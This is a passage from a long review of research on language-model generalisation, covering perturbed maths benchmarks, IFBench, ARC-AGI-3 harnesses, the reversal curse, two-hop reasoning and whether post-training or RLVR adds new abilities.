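The drops from new names and numbers alone are much less certain. A score of 87% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 3.4 points, but Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original scores as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov challenged this statistical treatment in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

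Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the open models again. For each model, they estimated

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bV + cγ + u

where p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original, and u allows some problems to be harder than others. The term γ adds up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question, so each extra digit raises it by about 1.

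The alteration had a significant effect on 8 of the 20 models when γ was left out of the calculation. Długosz and colleagues found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them in a similar range. Including γ made the effect insignificant in half of the remaining cases. In a separate check, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant effect under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a Python program.

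A statistically insignificant effect may still be real, and 8 out of 20 is more than chance would usually produce. Sceptics can also argue that trouble with larger numbers is a failure to generalise, as when GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones. But a weakness in arithmetic is a much narrower problem than an inability to reason. The effect was also not general, since GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the altered versions.

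### Details that should not matter

The largest drops in accuracy came from adding irrelevant details to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. When problems included irrelevant details like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

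*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 repeat of this test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the test problems that contained irrelevant details, so a language model wrote new irrelevant details for 945 questions. The drop in accuracy was almost the same as in the original study.

But many of the new details were arguably relevant. One was that the same bags had held 8 kilograms each the season before, which a solver might take as a hint about the current weight. GPT-5.5 therefore checked every detail and kept only the 117 questions whose detail it rated clearly irrelevant. In one of these, the detail was a discount for buying at least 50 items, but the customer was buying fewer. On these 117 questions, accuracy was at most 2 points lower with the details than without them, and none of the drops was statistically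 significant.

GPT-4o's result is the most informative because that version was available when the original study came out, so newer training can't explain why the drop disappeared. The problems themselves must account for much of the change, at least in the repeat.

But the check may have made the test too easy. GPT-5.5 removed the details it found unclear, and these may be the ones most likely to mislead any language model. With only 117 questions, the test can rule out a drop of 30 points but not one of two or three. Ambiguity also doesn't excuse every original error, since small kiwis should still be counted. The repeat is good evidence that 2026 models have no general inability to ignore irrelevant details, but it can't show how many of the original problems were flawed.

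### Unfamiliar constraints

Models can also fail when the instruction itself is unfamiliar. IFEval, a popular test of following instructions exactly, uses 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had overfitted to those 25 kinds. They built IFBench, a set of 300 prompts that adds 58 new kinds of constraint to real users' requests.

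Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, scored 28.9% on IFBench and 82.4% on IFEval, an older test. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval.

The comparison mixes unfamiliarity with difficulty, because the unfamiliar constraints were deliberately chosen to be challenging. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires every few words to be in French. Most people would also find these harder than a limit on the number of sentences.

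Another of their experiments separates the two better. They trained a model to follow constraints with one range of numbers and tested it on another, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in testing. It consistently did worse than a model trained on the test range. Both models were tested on the same range, so difficulty can't explain the gap. The first model had not fully learned to apply the rule regardless of the number. Training on a range wider than the test range worked about as well as training on the test range itself, and often better.

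More varied training also helped with new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more kinds of constraint and used RLVR to train an earlier checkpoint of Tülu 3 on these and the 25 from IFEval. The model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, although none of IFBench's 58 constraints was in the training data. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a gain of 19 points is far too large to be due to chance. However, it is weaker evidence of generalisation than it appears, because the 29 new kinds were designed to teach skills that IFBench also tests, such as counting and copying.

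The model also came to satisfy the constraints at the expense of general response quality. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests that quality, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. One example of this kind of over-training is a response to a question about how a flower shop should set its prices. The answer had to include certain words, and the response was mostly those words repeated.

These scores come from models available by mid-2025. The retrained models still did worse than OpenAI's o3. A high score from a newer model would not prove that it can follow constraints it has never seen, because Pyatkin and colleagues published the 58 kinds of constraint and developers can now train on them.

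### Base and tuned models on altered tests

If instruction tuning mainly teaches patterns, its benefits should shrink on altered or unfamiliar tests. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared the base and tuned versions of models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion weights. They gave each model 20 attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right.

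One of their tests, MedCalc, has over 1,000 medical calculations. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the base version did better than the tuned version in six of eight pairs. For Kimi K2, the largest model, the base version solved 76.2% and the tuned version 70.1%. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 51.7% and 44.9%. The difference was larger on GSM8K, where the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% and the tuned version solved 32.7 percentage points fewer. Eight worked examples in the prompt reduced that difference to about 4 points.

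Munjal and colleagues also used Math-Perturb Hard, which alters competition problems so that the familiar solution no longer works. The tuned Kimi K2 solved 94.2% of the original problems (MATH500) and 76.3% of the altered ones. The tuned Llama 3 70B fell from 59.8% to 22.2%. Drops like these are consistent with reliance on memorised solutions, but the altered problems may also be harder. Showing that tuning made a model more fragile would require a larger drop in the tuned version than in the base version.

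The MedCalc comparison has more serious problems. Munjal and colleagues made each base model start its 20 attempts with different words, but sampled the tuned models' attempts at random. More varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one, so this method may favour the base models. The two largest gaps also look like the result of an error, because the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, made by different developers, have identical scores in six of the seven categories.

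The results also depended on which program marked the answers. On MATH500, the base version of Qwen3-14B beat the tuned version by 10.8 points with one program and by 0.8 with another. For these reasons, the results are weak evidence that tuning teaches only surface patterns.

### ARC and practice on similar puzzles

Along with his definition, Chollet proposed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which is unrelated to the science questions of ARC-Challenge. A typical task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, so memorising the answers to other tasks doesn't help.

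The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, keeps some tasks unpublished to reduce the risk of contamination. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks in the first version scored 97% and 98%. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public solved each task. This shows that people can do the tasks without training, but not that a typical person would solve all of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private tasks.

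The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the grids with games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows Chollet's definition by comparing how many actions a model and a person need in a game they have never played. If people typically need 40 actions and a model needs 80, the model is half as efficient.

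ARC Prize's published results put the best model at about 0.5% when the test came out and at 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). These scores are hard to reconcile with the strongest sceptical claim, that models can only solve problems whose solutions their training supplied. The games were unpublished, and a model that could only repeat known solutions would not have identified the rules or even the goal.

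The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work. The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the 99.9% score shows that much of the remaining gap came from the test setup.

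OpenAI had made this point about an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol did badly with the official harness. With OpenAI's harness, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and a better memory is an advantage in a game. Still, the model's weights had not changed, so an inability to handle unfamiliar games does not fully explain its low scores.

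ARC's results are harder to interpret under Chollet's definition, which takes prior knowledge and experience into account. Suppose a person and a model both finish a new game in 40 actions, but the model has already practised on 100,000 similar games. The model has needed far more experience to match the person. People also bring experience, from years of handling objects and playing games, but nobody has a good way to measure both kinds of experience on the same scale.

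Costs raise a similar problem, because the number of actions doesn't measure the computing used during the test or the practice before it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Astra's run cost $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the other, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

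Keeping the games unpublished stops a model from memorising them, but developers can still train models on similar games. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months could therefore mean that models became better at exploring unfamiliar situations in general, or that training had made ARC's kind of game familiar. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related worry that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence.

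A fairer test would use a quite different kind of game, give it to models that had finished training before the game's makers showed it to anyone else, and let each model keep its earlier reasoning. If Astra did about as well on this game as on ARC-AGI-3, the sceptics would have to explain which familiar pattern it was using. If it scored close to zero again, practice on similar games would better explain most of its success on ARC-AGI-3.

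## Whether models draw the consequences of facts they are taught

McCarthy wanted his advice taker to work out the immediate consequences of whatever a person told it. To test a language model for this, researchers teach it facts that they have made up and then ask about something that follows from them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on two invented sentences, in separate training examples:

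- The founder of the Quillon Museum is Ilsa Venn.
- Ilsa Venn comes from Tarrow.

The easiest question, "Who founded the Quillon Museum?", follows the wording of the first sentence. "Which museum did Ilsa Venn found?" reverses it. "Which town does the museum's founder come from?" is harder because it requires combining both sentences. A person who remembered the sentences could answer all three questions. A model trained on them usually answers only the first correctly if it has to answer immediately, but it does much better when the sentences are in the prompt.

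### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*". In 30 of the facts the description always came before the name, and in another 30 the name came first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

When the description had come first in training, the largest model gave the correct name 96.7% of the time. When the name had come first, it gave the correct description 50.0% of the time. The second figure is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly. When the questions reversed the training order, the model scored 0.1% on facts taught with the description first and 0.0% on facts taught with the name first.

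The model also showed no partial learning of the reverse. Given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same data. This held for all 12 models in the comparison, which covered four sizes of GPT-3. Adding other facts stated in both orders did not help, nor did using a much larger dataset. But models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference.

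Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name the parents of famous people 79% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given those parents' names, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, which probably contained many more sentences that start with Tom Cruise than with his mother.

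Some true sentences, such as "A violin is an instrument", are not true in reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a reversal as valid only where there is a proper inverse relation, such as "founded" for "founder of".

### Why training in one direction leaves out the other

When a model trains on the sentence about the museum, its weights change so that "Ilsa Venn" becomes more likely after "The founder of the Quillon Museum is". Nothing in the sentence requires the model to predict "Quillon Museum" after a mention of Ilsa Venn. For a consistent reasoner the two directions would be linked, because

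p(museum | founder) = p(founder | museum) · p(museum) / p(founder)

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely museums, and each has a 0.1% chance of having Venn as its founder. If that chance rises to 90% for the Quillon Museum, the chance that a museum founded by Venn is the Quillon should rise from 0.1% to 0.9/(0.9 + 999 × 0.001), or about 47%. But a neural network computes the two probabilities separately from its weights, and training on one does not necessarily make the other consistent with it, which is why Berglund and colleagues call the training update myopic.

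Changing what the model has to predict changes the result, as it should if this explanation is right. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides, scored about 80% on one reversal test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and then backwards, with names kept intact. The museum sentence would become "Ilsa Venn is the Quillon Museum of founder The". This made the models much better at reversals. They also explain that a bigger collection of text doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many of them appear in only one order even among trillions of words.

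These methods may teach the model two separate facts rather than one it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that reversal worked only when training had made the model predict the item that the reverse question asks for. Inside the models, the two directions appeared to be stored separately.

### Two facts learned separately

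*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested models on two-step questions, which require combining two facts but not reversing either. It used 693 invented trios of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, were taught, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

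For 450 of the trios, training also included the two-step question and its answer, so the models had plenty of practice at this kind of question. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts. They did well on the two-step questions about these 243 when they could write out the steps, but no better than guessing when they had to answer immediately.

One possible cause is the order in which the network's layers store the facts. Text passes through the layers once for each new word, so the model can use Hay to look up Showing only if Showing is stored in a later layer. If storage order were the only problem, about half of the fact pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be about 50%. When Balesni and colleagues forced the first facts into earlier layers than the second, the models still failed.

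They suspect that the problem is the middle name, Hay. The model learns to produce the name in the first fact and to respond to it in the second, and the network may represent these differently. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads it as input. This explanation fits an earlier paper, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), which reports that models often find the middle item, but their later layers do not use it.

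Models did better when the two facts appeared in the same training document, but this may not show inference. A model that has read about Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly.

The more convincing success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. Llama 3 8B was taught that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, and was then asked questions such as who created her favourite language. Across 17 such datasets, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it had always combined them correctly, it would have answered about 64% of the two-step questions, but it answered roughly 20%. No document could have contained these answers, so the model must sometimes combine facts without writing out the steps, though it did so in fewer than a third of the cases where it could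 have.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) may explain why a real fact would help. The study trained models on made-up people, only some of whom appeared in text that combined facts about them. The models could answer new two-step questions about those people but never about the others, even with 97% accuracy on the single facts. Scala had appeared in many such texts and Nadia in none, so perhaps the middle item has to be familiar, although neither study tested this directly.

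Current models still often fail to combine facts they learned in training when they answer without reasoning first. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with irrelevant ones, the models correctly answered at least 94% of questions of up to three steps. At six steps, Kimi scored 29% and the other two did no better than chance. When the models had to recall real facts from training instead, they correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps, although they knew every fact involved.

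### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

The conditions in these comparisons differ in several ways, such as whether the facts are real or invented. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented documents or put the same documents in the prompt, and then asked the same questions.

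The experiments used Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset and three new ones. One had 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Another had 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp.

The largest dataset kept the structure of real knowledge but replaced the words. It covered 110 categories of animals and objects, described in 2,200 short articles. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". A model taught that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony should infer that gruds are rony. In the hardest test, the model was taught only which larger category a given category belonged to, and had to infer everything else about it.

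As a remedy, the researchers also tried fine-tuning the model on the facts together with inferences that a language model had drawn from them. The table compares the three ways of teaching.

| Test | Fine-tuning on the facts | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning on facts and inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Nearly perfect | About as good as the prompt |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Weakest | Somewhat better | Best |
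| Nonsense syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Best |
| Renamed categories: facts reworded | Weakest | A little better | Better than the facts alone |
| Renamed categories: facts reversed | Above chance | Much better | Much better |
| Renamed categories: syllogisms | Weakest | Much better | Much better |
| Renamed categories: only the larger category known | Weak | Barely better | Better, but still weak |

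The near-zero score for the celebrities overstates the model's failure to draw the inference. Each question had four possible names, so guessing would give 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it was biased towards names it had learned to write after a description, whatever the question was.

Fine-tuning did better with the renamed categories, probably because the articles contained other clues. A model trained on text saying that birds include eagles, and elsewhere that eagles have wings, can guess that eagles are birds without reversing the first statement. The hardest test removed most of these clues, and even the prompt barely helped on it.

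The comparison was slightly biased against prompting, because the prompt held only about one in eight of the articles in the largest dataset, though many facts were in more than one article. But the advantage of prompting depends on the model. On some tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense lowered the scores considerably, so nonsense words may also make a long prompt harder to use.

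Lampinen and colleagues found a similar difference when they taught a model a procedure. They invented a rule for transforming mathematical expressions, loosely based on calculus, in which "sin" becomes "meep". With only a few examples, the model learned the rule better from the prompt than from fine-tuning. As they added examples, fine-tuning improved, while results from the prompt stayed about the same.

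### Drawing the inferences before training

The remedy relies on the model being better at drawing inferences from text in its prompt than from text it was fine-tuned on. First, a language model rewrites each training sentence on its own, so "trillips are taller than zax" might become "zax are shorter than trillips". Then it receives the whole training set along with one document and writes down everything that follows from combining that document with the others. The developer fine-tunes on the original facts and these inferences together.

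Splitting the enlarged documents into single sentences also helped. If a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns little from the second.

But a model trained this way may be no better at inference. If the added text says that Ilsa Venn founded the Quillon Museum, the model can answer the reverse question by recalling that sentence, since the inference took place while the developer was preparing the data. This training is still useful to a developer who knows what users will ask, but the number of possible inferences grows quickly with the number of facts. A thousand facts make nearly 500,000 pairs, most of which imply nothing interesting, and someone has to decide which inferences to write out.

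### Latent learning

Psychologists have long known that rats learn things they have no immediate use for, which is called latent learning. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty will walk past food and water in a maze, but if it later becomes hungry, it will run straight to the food. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that language models mostly lack this ability because training stores what helps with the current prediction, in a form that suits that prediction.

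In one test, a small model trained from scratch learned 20,000 relations between made-up entities and the reverse of 19,800 of them. It scored close to zero on the 200 reversals left out of training, although it could reverse a relation given in the prompt. This is a more striking failure than the original reversal curse, because the model had seen thousands of examples showing that relations can be reversed.

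Another model learned secret codes. It could recite a code's definition and encode a message when given the definition. But working from memory, it scored near zero on messages that used only symbols it had seen in the definition and never in a coded message.

The proposed solution is closer to human memory for particular events. When the researchers put the right training document back into the prompt, among some irrelevant ones, the models did very well on both tests. But the models had to learn to use such documents from training examples that showed related facts side by side. Without those examples, they scored only about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codes. The researchers also chose the right document themselves, while a real system would have to find it.

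A model might instead recall the facts by writing them down before it answers. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested this on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. With fine-tuning alone, the model again generalised poorly. They then showed it examples of reasoning that recalls relevant facts and checks them, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

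On syllogisms, the reasoning model did about as well as one with the whole training set in its prompt. It kept this advantage on a second set of invented facts, which it had learned without practising reasoning about them. The earlier remedy, adding written-out inferences for the first set, gave no measurable benefit on the second, which supports the suspicion that it taught the model particular conclusions. The comparison models also had reinforcement learning, but without reasoning, so the extra training alone does not explain the difference.

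Pure reversals remained difficult. The model can't look up a fact backwards even when it reasons, but it can suggest answers and check each one forwards. For example, when asked which museum Ilsa Venn founded, it could list museums and recall the founder of each. This worked well above chance, but much less well than putting the facts in the prompt, because the model often made mistakes when checking its suggestions.

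For the opening example, these experiments suggest the following results.

| Question | Both facts in the prompt | Facts in the weights, immediate answer | Facts in the weights, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded the Quillon Museum? | Right | Right | Right |
| Which museum did Ilsa Venn found? | Right | Almost always wrong | Sometimes right |
| Which town does the museum's founder come from? | Usually right | No better than a guess | Usually right |

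Small changes to the example would alter the results. If Venn came from Paris and the model were asked which river runs through her home town, it might sometimes answer correctly at once, because it would be combining an invented fact with a familiar one.

### Facts that no document states

Fine-tuning can nevertheless teach a model a fact that appears nowhere in the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337", for example that it is 16,900 km from Sydney. No example named the city or gave its distance to a known city less than 2,000 km away. When asked to name the city without any reasoning, the model gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average across five hidden cities. When asked to pick out a typical local food from among those of neighbouring countries,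 it gave the correct one an average probability of 57%.

Other tests required models to combine even more evidence. Models trained on single coin flips could tell a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that lands heads 70% of the time, which takes at least 122 flips to do with 90% confidence. Of 24 GPT-3.5 models, 22 gave probabilities that correctly separated the two kinds of coin. However, models did poorly when the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, and they were only slightly better than a baseline at applying one learned function after another.

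In these tests, fine-tuning worked better than putting examples in the prompt, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities from examples of the distances in its prompt. But the prompt held at most 200 examples, compared with about 5,000 per city in fine-tuning, and the model could not reason before answering. GPT-4 did better from prompts in early trials, so the result is weak evidence about what newer models could do.

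The two sets of results are compatible because their training examples reward different things. A model that places City 50337 where Paris is can predict all of the city's distances more accurately, so training pushes the weights towards that fact even though no example states it. By contrast, storing the reverse of the museum sentence does not help predict "Ilsa Venn". The same reasoning applies to models that infer a bad character from bad advice, since the character helps predict every answer in the training set.

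The hidden fact also links to things the model already knows. Once the model treats City 50337 as Paris, it can use what it learned about French food in pretraining, much as it could with Nadia and Scala. Ilsa Venn and Tarrow aren't linked to anything the model already knows.

The model was also given thousands of distances to teach it a fact that fits in one sentence, "City 50337 is Paris". Treutlein and colleagues did not test how few would be enough, so the number needed may be much lower, but the result is not evidence that a model can get much out of a single statement.

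One result from Treutlein and colleagues looks like an exception to the reversal curse. After training on inputs and outputs of a simple function, such as adding 14, models could often work out the input from the output. The researchers think this is possible because the models learned to invert functions in pretraining. A model that has identified the function as "add 14" can subtract 14 from any output, including one it has never seen, but no calculation leads from Ilsa Venn's name to her museum.

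## Whether post-training adds ability or only gives access to it

If post-training only gives access to abilities that a model acquired in pretraining, a small amount of teaching can't take the model beyond those abilities, and a developer who wanted it to solve harder problems would eventually have to pretrain a better one. If post-training can also add abilities, the developer might succeed by giving the model better problems and more practice. The experiments with a thousand examples or a single mathematics problem suggest that post-training only gives access, but they mostly brought out things the base models could already do some of the time.

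Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, then in one sense it can solve the problem, but not reliably.

### How much information a model still needs

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the hypothesis precise by measuring how much one has to add to a model before it does a task well. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

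C(T_δ | θ) = min{len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ}

Here T is the task, δ is the target score and θ is the model's weights. P is a computer program that can use those weights, and len(P) is its length in bits. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score using the model. Without a language model, a program that solved school mathematics problems would have to be very long, because it would need to handle English as well as arithmetic. With a good model, it might need only a few worked examples to put in the prompt. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model allows short programs to do many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

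No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and kept the best of each length. Some programs put examples in the prompt, some fine-tuned the model on stored examples, and others stored extra weights from an earlier fine-tuning run. The researchers compressed the examples with the model itself, so text the model predicted well took up little space.

Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of which was the script that runs the model. Without such help, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6%, though part of the difference may be due to answer format. With 151 kilobytes, Olmo 3 32B solved 78.4%.

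Getting the best score from a pretrained model could take a much longer program. Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes for mathematics and 3.1 megabytes for following instructions. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, needed about 6.2 gigabytes for mathematics, roughly the size of a complete new set of its weights. After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to either model.

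These results are strong evidence that most of what the models needed was already in their weights, since 545 bytes is too little to teach English and arithmetic. But a short program can still add something new. The key to a cipher that swaps the letters of the alphabet fits in 12 bytes, and pretraining can't supply a key that someone has just made up. The measure also counts only the size of the finished program, not the training needed to find it, and a small set of extra weights can come from training on hundreds of thousands of examples.

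The measure also gives stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. SmolLM3's best mathematics score was 58.4% before post-training and 82.8% after it. Post-training may have added ability, or a program that nobody found might have raised the pretrained model's score. These models were also post-trained on training material for both the mathematics and the instruction tests.

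Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) took the hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving after a few examples, but found that on many tasks it kept improving as they added fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a higher target score can require more information, which is why the definition includes δ. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the strongest form of the hypothesis. How superficial post-training is then depends on the target score, and the definition sets no maximum length for a short program.

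### Instruction tuning compared with worked examples

If instruction tuning only gives access to abilities the base model already has, a good prompt should reveal them too. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) compared 90 fine-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families with base models that had worked examples in their prompts. There was a statistically significant correlation between which tasks were hard for the base models and which were hard for the tuned ones. On six tasks unlike those in the tuning data, the tuned models solved none that the base models failed.

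The correlation alone is weak evidence of a limit. If a student scores 30, 50 and 70 in three subjects before a course and 50, 70 and 90 after it, the two sets of marks are perfectly correlated, even though the student has learnt something in every subject. The failure to solve any additional task is stronger evidence, but six tasks is a small sample, and the largest model had only 13 billion weights. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also did not check whether the test questions were in the pretraining data. Their models learned from example answers, so the results do not show what reinforcement learning can add.

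### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested RLVR by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

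pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. Suppose one attempt out of 10 is correct. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts, 126 leave out the correct one, so pass@5 is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for a single try. With enough attempts, even rare successes show up. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

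If RLVR added new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails in hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite on most tests. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems similar to its training problems.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
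| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score with one attempt per problem, but reduced the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The results were similar for programming and for problems with images.

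Lucky guesses could help the base model here. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the problems each model rarely solved. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. Guessing can hardly explain the pattern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

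The pattern has exceptions. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, the team trained six versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each with a different algorithm. Given 256 attempts at each problem, all six scored higher than the base model, by up to 1.2 points. In a sample of 51 programming problems, a trained model solved one that its starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also claim that the base model already contains the trained model's lines of reasoning, because it predicts the trained model's solutions well. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two AIME problems and averages how well the base model predicts each word of a solution. A 1,000-word solution could contain one crucial step that the base model would take once in a million attempts, and that step would change the average by little more than 1%.

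Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve. A Qwen model fine-tuned on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model however many attempts each was allowed. The limit the team found therefore applies to the RLVR methods they tested, in which the model learns from its own attempts, not to all post-training.

### Problems gained and lost

A fall in pass@256 is a net result and may hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training. Some problems the base model had not solved in 256 attempts became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. When training used only problems on which all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on both benchmarks. Training on problems the model already solved more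 often could lower pass@256.

These results suggest that the losses come partly from too much training on easy problems, which makes a model repeat its most common solution instead of producing others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method for preserving a model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from preserving this ability. The paper recommends reporting which problems a model stops being able to solve during training, much as Harmon and colleagues counted the answers that changed from right to wrong. It also says that the method only preserves what the base model could already do.

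Longer training is another proposed answer to Yue and colleagues. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, a project in which prolonged reinforcement learning extended what a model could do on puzzles that its base model handled badly. But in the table above, extra training reduced the number of problems the model could solve, so longer training is not enough on its own, and the kind of problem probably matters too.

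### Problems the starting model never solved

RLVR has difficulty with problems that a model never solves. The usual methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

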